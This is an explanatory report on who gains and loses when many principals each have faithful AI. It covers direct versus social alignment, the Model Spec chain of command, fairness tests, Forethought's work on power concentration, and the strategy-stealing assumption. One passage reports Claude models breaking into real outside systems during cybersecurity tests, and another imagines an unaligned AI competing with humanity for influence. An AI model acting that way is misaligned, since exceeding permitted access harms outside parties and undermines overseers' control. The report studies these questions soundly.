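# Who gains and who loses when AI systems faithfully serve many different principals

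## What it means for AI systems to serve many principals faithfully

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Most of it concerns the relationship between one AI system and whoever directs it, and the danger that the system will pursue something else. A different problem appears once many people, firms and governments each have a capable system that works as intended, because these principals want different things and hold very unequal amounts of money and power. Whether faithful systems would be enough for an acceptable outcome is a question of economics and politics as much as engineering.

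For example, a tenant, her landlord and the city could each have an AI system that does exactly what its side wants. The tenant rents a flat in an old building for €1,400 a month and wants to stay at the same rent when her lease ends in the spring. The landlord wants to renovate the flat and let it for €1,900. The city wants a larger building on the plot, with forty more homes. The tenant's system reads the lease, finds that the landlord gave notice too late, and drafts an objection. The landlord's system corrects the notice and lines up builders, while the city's prepares a rezoning plan and an offer for the plot. All three systems work correctly, but at most one of the three parties can get everything it asked for.

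The systems may still do some good. They might take a week to reach a bargain that would have taken three sets of lawyers a year, in which the city buys the plot, the landlord takes a profit, and the tenant gets money to move. How much she gets depends on her bargaining power. If her lease lets her delay the building work by a year, she can ask for a good part of what the delay would cost. If she has no such right and no savings, even a perfectly faithful system can do little more than find her a cheaper flat further out.

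### Principals and faithful AI

A *principal* is the person, firm or government whose goals an AI system is meant to pursue. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains that principals delegate because the agent may have greater abilities, better knowledge, or time that costs less. The agent needs some discretion to be useful, but that discretion causes trouble when its goals differ from the principal's. With human agents, economists usually take this difference as given and look for contracts that reward the agent for doing what the principal wants. The builder of an AI system has some control over its goals, so the task is to give it the right ones.

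Serving a principal faithfully can fail at three points. The principal has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure to convey with a man who is getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone calls and wakes his boss, but the man meant his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan".

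A *faithful AI*, called "intent-aligned" in the literature, is an AI system that reliably tries to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, described such a system in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition doesn't require the system to be skilled. A tenant's system can be faithful and still lose to a landlord's system that knows the case law better, so two faithful systems may be worth very different amounts to the people they serve.

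It can also be unclear what a principal "wants." Suppose the tenant, furious at the notice, tells her system to send the landlord an insulting email the night before they are due to negotiate. A literal system would send it. A system that treated its prediction of what she would want once calm as her real wish might hold the email back without telling her. OpenAI rejects both approaches in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the relevant passage, which also uses an angry email as an example. The model can point out what the user may come to regret, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning the humans that they are being idiots and letting them be idiots. A faithful AI in this sense informs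 its principal's choice and then carries it out, even if it predicts she will regret it.

### Flexible influence

*Flexible influence* is money, computing power, land, votes or any other power that its holder can decide how to use later. The tenant's savings are highly flexible. Her right to delay the building work is less flexible because she can use it only against this landlord, though she may be able to trade it for cash. The concept lets an observer compare principals whose aims, such as a quiet home, a profit and forty new dwellings, have no common unit. Almost every principal can use money or political power, and the observer can track how much of each they hold without first deciding whose aims are better.

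Christiano uses the term in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), and the discussion below the post exposed a difficulty with it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, and a competitor can exploit the gap. Christiano replied that the principal need not give detailed and possibly foolish orders such as "start a car company". She can tell the system to make her money and keep her in control of it, and decide later what the money is for. Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described systems that follow much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, and said he suspected Christiano of switching to the broad reading whenever he needed the system to be competitive.

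It is fair to grant the broad reading here, because it gives faithful AI its best chance. Even on that reading, another of Dai's points holds. People can keep a good share of flexible influence and still get a bad outcome, because the outcome also depends on what they value and how they use their share. Christiano partly conceded this, writing that he was worried about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it.

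### Developer, operator and user

In practice, up to three parties direct an AI system, rather than the single one assumed so far. The *developer* trains the model, the *operator* builds it into a product or service, and the *user* gives it work to do. They have different powers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Operators (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room remains.

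OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how one system can answer to all its principals through a "chain of command". Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. At the top are hard rules, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb, which neither operators nor users can override. Below them are defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. For instance, the model has a default against abusing people, but a user can generally have it mock her. Tone can shift with the context alone, while truthfulness is a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can change.

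This layering affects who counts as having a faithful AI. Suppose the tenant has no system of her own and asks the assistant in the landlord's repairs app whether she can refuse the higher rent. An AI company is the developer, the landlord is the operator, and she is only the user. The assistant can be polite and truthful with her and still decline to answer because the landlord has told it to discuss only repairs. Counting AI users therefore overstates how many people have a system that works for them against a party with more authority over it.

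### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit draw the central distinction in this subject, between direct and social alignment. *Direct alignment* means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. *Social alignment* means that the system pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They use "operator" broadly, for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, though they note that these may be separate parties. This report calls direct alignment faithfulness to the principal.

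Direct alignment depends on what the operator wants, so the same software can cause the same social harm with or without failing its operator. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network. It works, but it also makes politics more polarised. If Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, the system has failed him, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, direct alignment is intact and the failure is purely social.

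The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of what economists call externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Surveillance is one example. Another is a fall in wages when AI systems displace workers and too few new jobs appear, which affects people through market prices. The landlord's system imposes the same kind of externality if it helps push up rents across the district. Korinek and Balwit do not ask for every externality to be eliminated. A system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having if society would choose that balance of benefit and harm.

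In two special cases direct alignment would bring social alignment with it. The operator might be a perfect altruist who gives everyone else's welfare the same weight as their own. Few people are, and Korinek and Balwit add that an altruist who misjudges what society prefers becomes a dictator. Alternatively, society itself might operate the system. But then society needs a consistent set of preferences for the system to follow, and it may not have one. The three parties to the flat could easily rank the options for the building like this:

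| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | leave as it is | renovate | replace |
| Landlord | renovate | replace | leave as it is |
| City | replace | leave as it is | renovate |

A tenant, a landlord and a city might vote on whether to leave a building alone, renovate it or replace it, comparing two options at a time. Suppose the tenant and the city prefer leaving it alone to renovating it, the tenant and the landlord prefer renovating it to replacing it, and the landlord and the city prefer replacing it to leaving it alone. Each option then loses to another by majority vote, so an AI system instructed to do what the majority prefers would have no answer. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few mild conditions has this kind of problem, unless it lets one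 person decide.

Korinek and Balwit fall back on a more modest standard. People who disagree about much still agree on some rankings, for example that saving lives is desirable, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never goes against those agreed rankings. Their example is a pair of corporations whose AI systems compete for customers. Each gain for one is a loss for the other, but society permits competition within the law, so both systems pass. A landlord's system that raises the rent by lawful means would presumably pass as well. Even the practicable form of social alignment therefore does not settle how much the tenant ends up with. The area of agreement also tends to shrink as the group grows, so a standard for all of humanity would rest on the fewest agreed rankings.

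Having AI systems weigh society's interests also has drawbacks. If the tenant's system gave equal weight to the forty households waiting for homes, it might advise her to leave without objecting. That system would be better for society, but she would have no advocate while the landlord still had his. OpenAI mostly favors direct alignment. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, because a company that trained its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society would be ruling on morality for everybody. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the venture. Limits on what an AI system will do for its principal are a possible remedy, to be considered alongside the others.

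### Assuming faithfulness

Everything that follows assumes, without predicting, that AI systems are faithful, in order to show which problems would remain. If the outcome is bad even when every system does as its principal wants, then no progress on direct alignment will be enough on its own. In a 2021 conversation with Filan, Christiano guessed that the risk of misalignment makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, but he also listed dangers that would remain without it. Change could come so fast that conflicts which once took generations to build up arrive within a few years. He compared a nuclear war in such a world to one today, which a person could reasonably blame on the industrial revolution or on a failure of coordination. He also feared that AI would change how people talk to one another and work out what they want. This complicates the definition of faithfulness,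 because it is hard to judge a system by its principal's wishes alone if the system helped to form them.

AI systems in late 2026 only partly meet this assumption. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October, lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values that are meant to operate within fixed limits, but the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models had pursued the assigned task recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way, though without concealment or goals of their own.

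The assessment starts with the tests that an acceptable outcome must pass. The next question is whether each party keeps its share when everyone has an equally good AI. This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that others of similar size can copy, for their own ends, any strategy one party uses to gain influence. The assessment then covers people who work for a living, how wealth compounds among owners, and the value of having a better AI agent than one's neighbour. After that, it covers losses that every principal would rather avoid, advantages that others cannot copy, and whether most people keep any political say. The remedies come last because judging them depends on all these earlier topics.

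## Deciding what counts as an acceptable outcome

Two people can agree on every forecast of wages and profits under faithful AI and still disagree about whether the result is acceptable. One may care whether the poorest can live on what they have, and the other whether the richest can rewrite the law. Five questions separate these concerns. Is anyone worse off in absolute terms (the floor test)? How is the total divided between people (shares)? Can most people still change the rules (say)? Would everyone prefer some available alternative (efficiency)? Do resources go to things worth having, and can people still undo their mistakes (long-run value)?

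### An example society

The tests are easier to compare on one set of numbers. Before automation, a hypothetical society of 100 people has one owner, 39 savers and 60 workers. Their total income is 100 units a year, an average of 1 each. Wages account for 65 units, and all 100 people earn the same wage. The remaining 35 units are income from capital, such as profits, rent and interest. The owner receives 40 per cent of this capital income, the savers 55 per cent and the workers 5 per cent.

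| | People | Wages each | Capital income each | Total each | Group's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 0.65 | 14.00 | 14.65 | 15% |
| Savers | 39 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 45% |
| Workers | 60 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 41% |

The owner's income is about 22 times a worker's. Wages make up 96 per cent of a worker's income, 57 per cent of a saver's and 4 per cent of the owner's. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0 for wages and about 0.70 for capital income. For total income it is 0.35 × 0.70, or about 0.25, because 35 per cent of the total comes from capital. The society is fairly equal only while most income comes from work, and automation may change that.

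### What each test measures

An outcome passes the floor test if nobody falls below where they started, so the relevant number is the worker's 0.68, adjusted for prices. People seem to care a lot about a floor when they don't know where they will end up. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested this on students. They first practised by choosing a principle and drawing a slip that assigned them to an income class and listed what they would have earned there under each principle. Groups then had to agree on one principle. They did, and overwhelmingly chose the highest average income subject to a floor, rather than the principle Rawls expected.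 *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) likewise found that participants in an experimental democracy generally accepted stark inequality as long as they had a strong income floor.

A floor doesn't limit inequality above it. Suppose the society's income grew tenfold while each worker's share fell from 0.68 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Her income would nearly triple, to 2, so the outcome would pass. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that inequality has no moral importance once everyone has enough, would see no problem if 2 is enough. *Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of Liam Shields's work on sufficiency, explains why this puzzles people who start from a presumption of equality. The inequality above the threshold need not come from anyone's choices, effort or sacrifice, yet on this view it is not a matter of justice. The experiments don't settle the question either,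 because a high payoff in a laboratory gives nobody power over the other participants afterwards, whereas a high income in a society often does.

The main reason to look at shares as well is that some things are in fixed supply, such as land in a particular valley or seats in a parliament, and people compete for them with whatever flexible influence they have. A worker with 2 units could lose every auction for a plot to someone whose income had grown faster. But shares can improve without helping anybody. If the owner's 14 units of capital income were destroyed, each worker's share would rise from 0.68 to 0.79 per cent while her income stayed the same.

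The income table doesn't show how much say people have. If each person has one vote, the 60 workers can outvote everyone else, although they receive only 41 per cent of the income. A government that depends on people's work and taxes also has reasons beyond their votes to listen to them. Say is valuable partly because people who can change the rules can repair the floor or the shares later. But it doesn't guarantee good decisions, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that a majority can ban something it cares little about even if a minority values it highly, and that people may vote to show loyalty to a social group rather than to get a good result.

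To apply the efficiency test to the example society, suppose a polluted river runs through it, and each person values a unit spent on cleaning the river at one-fiftieth of a unit spent on herself. Nobody would pay for the cleaning on her own. But if each of the 100 people paid 0.01, they would raise a whole unit for the river, which each of them values at 0.02. Everyone would gain, so the society fails the efficiency test as long as the river stays dirty. A 1 per cent income tax would raise the same unit and leave every saver and worker better off, but the owner would pay almost 0.15 for a benefit of 0.02. The tax would win a vote by 99 to 1, but the owner would prefer to leave the river dirty, so it is not an alternative that everyone prefers.

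The same unanimity requirement makes efficiency a weak test by itself. If one person had all 100 units and cared about nobody else, any transfer would leave that person worse off, so the arrangement could count as efficient.

Long-run value is the hardest to assess, because it depends on what people do with their incomes. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests that a society can put itself in a good position before it knows where it wants to go, for example by becoming materially rich, avoiding war, keeping the risk of catastrophe very low and leaving many futures possible. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. An assessor can check most of these conditions without a theory of the good life. It is harder to judge whether resources then go to things worth having, because people disagree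 about what those are.

### Whether people will come to want the same things

If everyone eventually wanted the same good things, it would hardly matter who held the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreement is unlikely, because most people with power would have to reach the same view, the view would have to be correct, and those people would have to care enough to act on it. They were surprised how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

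People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these help with nearly any aim. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support curing a disease. Once diseases are cured, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wishes left in it, and the second might find such a life nearly worthless. Pressure to conform also makes agreement look deeper than it is. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government.

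AI could remove much disagreement by correcting mistakes of fact and logic. But people who start from different values, or reflect in different ways, may still disagree widely even after every mistake is corrected. They may also not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after endless reflection he would spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. People can also ask AI advisers how to carry out their existing worldview, much as politicians do with human advisers, without asking whether it is wrong.

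Wealth might make people more generous, since most want only so much for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but note how little of this generosity the very rich show. Billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some people also have unlimited personal wants, such as more years of life or a larger art collection than a rival's.

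Their most fundamental argument applies whether or not moral facts exist. If they do, the truth will probably seem alien to most people, who may decline to act on it or avoid learning it. If they don't, different people have no common view to converge on. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

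This pessimism depends on a demanding target. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and they argue that even a universe full of free and happy beings might fall far short of that. The target for an acceptable outcome can be lower. Existing agreement on health, safety and freedom helps more with this lower target, but it doesn't settle what to do with great wealth once those needs are met.

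### How far trade can replace agreement

People can make trades even if they never agree. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Faithful AI systems could find many more such bargains and make them easier to enforce.

How well this works depends on how easily each side's values are satisfied. A person who wants a secure home, good company and a thriving human civilisation in the Milky Way gains little from a second galaxy. By contrast, someone who wants as many flourishing beings as possible has values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's possible reach, so by her standards a perfect society confined to the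 Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

These two people can reach an excellent bargain in which the first gets the Milky Way and the second gets the rest. Each gets nearly everything they wanted, so it hardly matters that the second has billions of times more resources. If all values were this easily satisfied, a high enough floor could largely replace the shares test.

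Two people with linear values are in a much worse position. Without a deal, someone who controls 1 per cent of the resources gets about 1 per cent of the value she could have had with all of them, so the value she gets depends almost entirely on the size of her share. She could look for a "hybrid" use of resources that serves both parties, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. But the best use for one will often be almost worthless to the other, and sometimes similar people have the least to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two believers who both put worship first but worship different gods. Either could probably strike a better deal with an environmentalist. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate the most that such people could gain. In the most optimistic case, two people with linear values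 each control a galaxy and find a hybrid that is nearly perfect for both, and each gets twice the value she had before.

Larger gains are possible when people also share a weaker preference, as with the polluted river. The paper describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulated copies of himself, and values a flourishing civilisation only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all built civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much as his one galaxy of copies, so he would be a thousand times better off. The gain grows with the number of people who share power, which is an argument for dividing resources widely.

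But each person would rather everyone else switched while he carried on making copies. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that prevent this, even with very advanced AI, so they look to elected governments that tax people and fund what they vote for. Their result also depends on whether people give more when each unit they give brings in contributions from everyone else. Some people would not, because they spend a fixed fraction of their income on causes whatever the price.

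The prospect of trade has made MacAskill more optimistic about the future. He once put its expected value, provided humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now says 5 to 10 per cent. Threats could destroy much of the gain, since someone can extort resources by credibly threatening to do what the other side hates. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because it could leave the people with the best values with nothing to trade.

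### How many people need to hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* quantifies this last point with a model of three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values, whatever those are, and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as much space for something incompatible. "Easygoers", who are by far the most common, care mainly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. In an auction of space, the easygoers bid up the prices nearby, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap remainder. The future then achieves a fraction of its possible value equal to the bodhisattvas' share of these two groups. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, for example, it achieves three-quarters.

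If bodhisattvas make up a fraction p of the population and rivals a fraction q, then N randomly chosen powerholders include at least one of either with probability 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. When they do, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). The expected value is the product of the two. With one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people, the expected value is 0.01 per cent of the possible value for a single ruler, 1 per cent for 100 powerholders, 9 per cent for 1,000 and 43 per cent for 10,000. Beyond about 100,000 it levels off at 50 per cent, since more powerholders then add bodhisattvas and rivals in equal proportion.

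If there were also a fourth type, a "destroyer" who could ruin everything alone, each extra powerholder would also add a small risk of total loss. With one destroyer in a million people, the expected value falls from 43 per cent at 10,000 powerholders to 18 per cent at a million. The author thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. Weighing this risk against the benefits of shared projects and better moral debate, the author puts the ideal number of powerholders at 10,000 to a million.

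The model's inputs are guesses, and the author's range for the rate of bodhisattvas alone runs from one in four people to one in a million. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. The more important problem for an assessor is that an outcome could score as well as possible on diversity and still leave nearly everyone with no power, since a million powerholders are about one in 8,000 of the people alive today. The analysis leaves out unfairness and illegitimate seizures of power, and the author says that counting them would probably favour spreading power more widely. Shares and say therefore need separate tests, even if long-run value matters most.

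### Choosing the tests before seeing the projections

An assessor should write down the tests and their thresholds before looking at any projection of who gains, because the projections will show which groups do well by which standard, and people's sense of fairness tends to follow their interests. In a laboratory experiment, Bjerk (2016), *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, found that participants' preferences about redistribution became more extreme as they became more certain of their own income. Most seemed to want redistribution as insurance against bad luck, which appeals less to people who know they won't need it. In the example society, an owner who expects capital income to soar has reason to prefer the floor test, while a worker who expects her wage to vanish has reason to prefer the shares test.

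Bargains between countries run into the same problem. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the US and China when each has an even chance of using advanced AI to dominate the other. Each holds 10 units of resources, and the winner would have 10,000 and the loser 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer to split the total and take 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent, it would rather gamble than split evenly, and the other side has to accept a smaller share or none.

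The paper also acknowledges that deciding early has a drawback, because people commit themselves before they have had time to reflect and learn. This drawback is much smaller for a set of tests than for a treaty, because an assessor can revise the tests. If she has set the floor at a worker's starting income of 0.68 and later learns that housing costs have doubled, she has a good reason to raise it. She should be more suspicious of a revision that occurs to her only after she has seen whose low income it would make acceptable.

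## Testing whether shares persist when everyone has an equally good AI

The optimistic baseline removes most of the ways AI could change how a society divides its influence. It assumes that everyone has a faithful AI, that all the AIs are equally good, and that each party starts with the money, land and other flexible influence it already holds. Each party should then keep its share, because anyone who sees a rival gaining ground can do what the rival does. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a theorem about games that follow this logic. Paul Christiano then asked how far the real world resembles such a game.

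### A game with a fixed total

Suppose n players compete for all the land in a valley. Each chooses an action from the same set. The result may also depend on some fact X that nobody knows in advance, such as where the river will flood. Player i receives a share sᵢ(X, a₁, …, aₙ) of the land, where a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions.

The game is *unit-sum* if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what others lose. It is *symmetric* if the rules treat all players alike, so that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. In a symmetric game, no player has better tools or a law in his favour.

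Players can form coalitions, which plan their members' actions together and count their shares as one total. A coalition's plan, or *policy*, can involve chance. For example, a coalition might roll dice to decide whether its members settle by the river or in the hills.

### How a large coalition keeps its share

Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the policies of everyone outside it, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever X is.

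1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as one rival with m players. The rival has at most 1/k of all players, so the coalition has at least (k − 1)m.
2. Divide the coalition into k − 1 teams of m players each. Any remaining members can do whatever they like, as long as they choose without regard to what the teams and the rival do.
3. Have each team copy the rival's policy. If the rival rolls dice, each team rolls its own dice with the same odds.
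4. The rival and the k − 1 teams are now k groups of the same size that choose in the same way. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share, e.
5. The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so ke is at most 1 and e is at most 1/k.
6. The rival therefore expects at most 1/k, and the coalition expects the rest, which is at least (k − 1)/k.

With k = 100, the valley might have 1,000 players, of whom 990 belong to the coalition and ten to the rival. The coalition forms 99 teams of ten. If the rival sends seven people to the riverbank and three to the hills, every team does the same. Each of the 100 identical groups expects 1 per cent of the land, so the coalition expects 99 per cent. Nobody in the coalition needs to know whether the riverbank is a good place to settle, because a flood would ruin the rival's plan along with all the copies.

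The teams don't have to coordinate. Players need shared dice only within a team, just as the rival's players do, and against a single rival each member can act alone. This helps because a large coalition probably has more trouble keeping its plans secret than a small one. Communication matters more in other strategies. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others, and calculates separate values for coalitions with full and with partial communication.

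Copying is harder outside the formal game. A family in the hills can't copy "settle the riverbank where you live". It would have to copy a more general rule, such as "settle the wettest land within a day's walk", and it may not be obvious which rule a rival's behaviour follows.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee matches a coalition's size only at certain sizes, because k must be a whole number:

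| Coalition's share of the players | Share of the total it can secure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 85% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | no guarantee |

A coalition of 60 players facing a rival of 40 can form only one team of 40, so its other 20 members add nothing to the guarantee. No higher guarantee holds for every game, because in some symmetric games 60 per cent of the players can get no more than half.

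In one such game, five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the rarer colour split the total equally. Two players form a pair and pick one colour each. The other three form a coalition and may see the pair's choices first. If all three pick blue, the pair's red player is the only one on the rarer colour and takes everything. If two pick blue and one picks red, that player splits the total with the pair's red player. The results are the same with the colours swapped. The coalition therefore gets at most 50 per cent of the total, despite having 60 per cent of the players.

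With seven players, a coalition of four can pick two of each colour and take at least two-thirds of the total from the other three, who lose because their number is odd.

A majority can also do far better than its size suggests. In Taylor's Theorem 1, each player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the total. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, and 51 of 100 players secretly draw one at random and all name it. Each of the other 49 has one chance in 1,000 of matching it, so together they expect less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A longer list of numbers would leave them with even less. By Taylor's theorem, a symmetric unit-sum game can give any majority a share as close to the whole as one likes.

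A small principal may therefore do well in a particular game, but no strategy protects her in every game, even when the games are all symmetric and everyone has an equally good AI. The outcome of this game depends on secrecy, because if the 49 learned the number, they could name it too and collect 49 per cent.

### From the theorem to the strategy-stealing assumption

Real players aren't identical, so Christiano treats equal amounts of resources as if they were equal players. He imagines an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals people don't share) with 1 per cent of the world's resources. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Humanity could then divide into 99 such groups and expect to keep 99 per cent.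 The same reasoning applies when the rival is another person, firm or government with a faithful AI.

The name comes from a proof about games such as gomoku, where two players take turns placing stones, each trying to get five in a row. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were second, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof doesn't show which moves either player should make.

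The word "stealing" caused some confusion in the comments on Christiano's post. Wei Dai worried that a rival might follow a long-term plan that people could not observe or understand. Christiano replied that he pictured a faithful AI using whatever procedure the rival had used to find its plan, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves. Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Christiano's reply adds to Taylor's theorem, in which the coalition has to know its rival's policy. Under Christiano's assumption, equally good planning can replace that knowledge, so more depends on the AIs being equally good.

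The assumption also has to cover rivals with a fixed goal. A faithful AI must translate "a plan to achieve this goal" into "a plan to gain resources my principal can use later", and Christiano said the assumption was meant to express this translation. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both can gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only at the end, when the maximiser builds the paperclips.

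Christiano thinks this is a good approximation because much of people's long-run influence comes from the resources they control, and most ways of gathering resources work for almost any purpose. Money is the easiest case. An AI that knows how a rival makes money can do the same and have the proceeds paid into a different account. If widespread copying lowers the strategy's returns, it lowers them for the rival too.

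The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund then splits its remaining $900,000 into nine funds, each the size of the competitor and using the competitor's strategy. If all ten earn the same return on average, the original owner's share stays at 90 per cent. A lasting difference in growth, however, would eventually leave the slower side with almost nothing. The essay gives an example in which a rival triples its money every year while the other side only doubles its own. If each began with half, the rival would have about 98 per cent after ten years.

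Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, not as strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The assessment of advantages that others cannot copy covers these. As a default, the assumption is useful even if it is false, because anyone who predicts that shares will shift has to explain which difference between the parties shifts them and by how much.

### What persisting shares mean for inequality

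If everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, everyone's share stays the same. Let wᵢ be party i's wealth and g the factor by which all wealth grows. Party i's new share is gwᵢ divided by the sum of all the gwⱼ, and g cancels out.

Suppose capital income in the example society doubles from 35 units a year to 70 and the shares persist. The owner's capital income rises from 14 to 28, and each worker's rises from about 0.03 to 0.06. The owner still receives 480 times as much capital income as a worker, and the Gini coefficient for capital income is still about 0.70, but the gap in units between the owner's capital income and a worker's has doubled. Strategy-stealing protects an unequal starting point as well as an equal one. Christiano was asking whether humanity as a whole would lose influence to unaligned AI, so this was not a defect for his purpose, but it matters a great deal when comparing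 one person with another.

Taylor's theorem is even less reassuring about who gets what. If each 1 per cent of the society's capital counts as one player, the owner has 40 players, the savers 55 and the workers five. A coalition of savers and workers can secure half the total with its 60 players, but the savers' 55 could do so alone. The workers add nothing to this guarantee, so it gives the savers no reason to offer them anything. The owner has no guarantee either, because in a game like Theorem 1's the other 60 players could take nearly everything. But in a version of the colour game with 40 colours, the owner's 40 players could get half.

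The theorem also covers only a coalition's total, not how its members divide it. In the game with red and blue, the three players who could secure half might share it equally and get a sixth each. But two of them could agree to pool their winnings and exclude the third, with one picking red and the other blue. There would then be two players on each colour before the third chose, so whichever colour he picked would become the more common one and he would get nothing. The coalition's total would still be half, consistent with the theorem.

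The same thing could happen on a larger scale. "Humanity keeps 99 per cent" would still be true if a few people held almost all of it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. No 25 people hold that much influence today, so the estimate implies a substantial chance that shares would not persist among people with faithful AI.

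The test also needs to define carefully what people hold at the start. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When someone hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it serves the employer's values. People's values could likewise remain competitive after their labour no longer is, if AI systems work on their behalf. That helps people who have resources for their AI systems to use. Someone whose main asset is her ability to work could lose most of what she has even if no rival outplays her.

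### Making the assumption more precise

Giving everyone the same software may not give them equally good AI, because the same system could be much better at pursuing some goals than others. Evan Hubinger shows why in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020).

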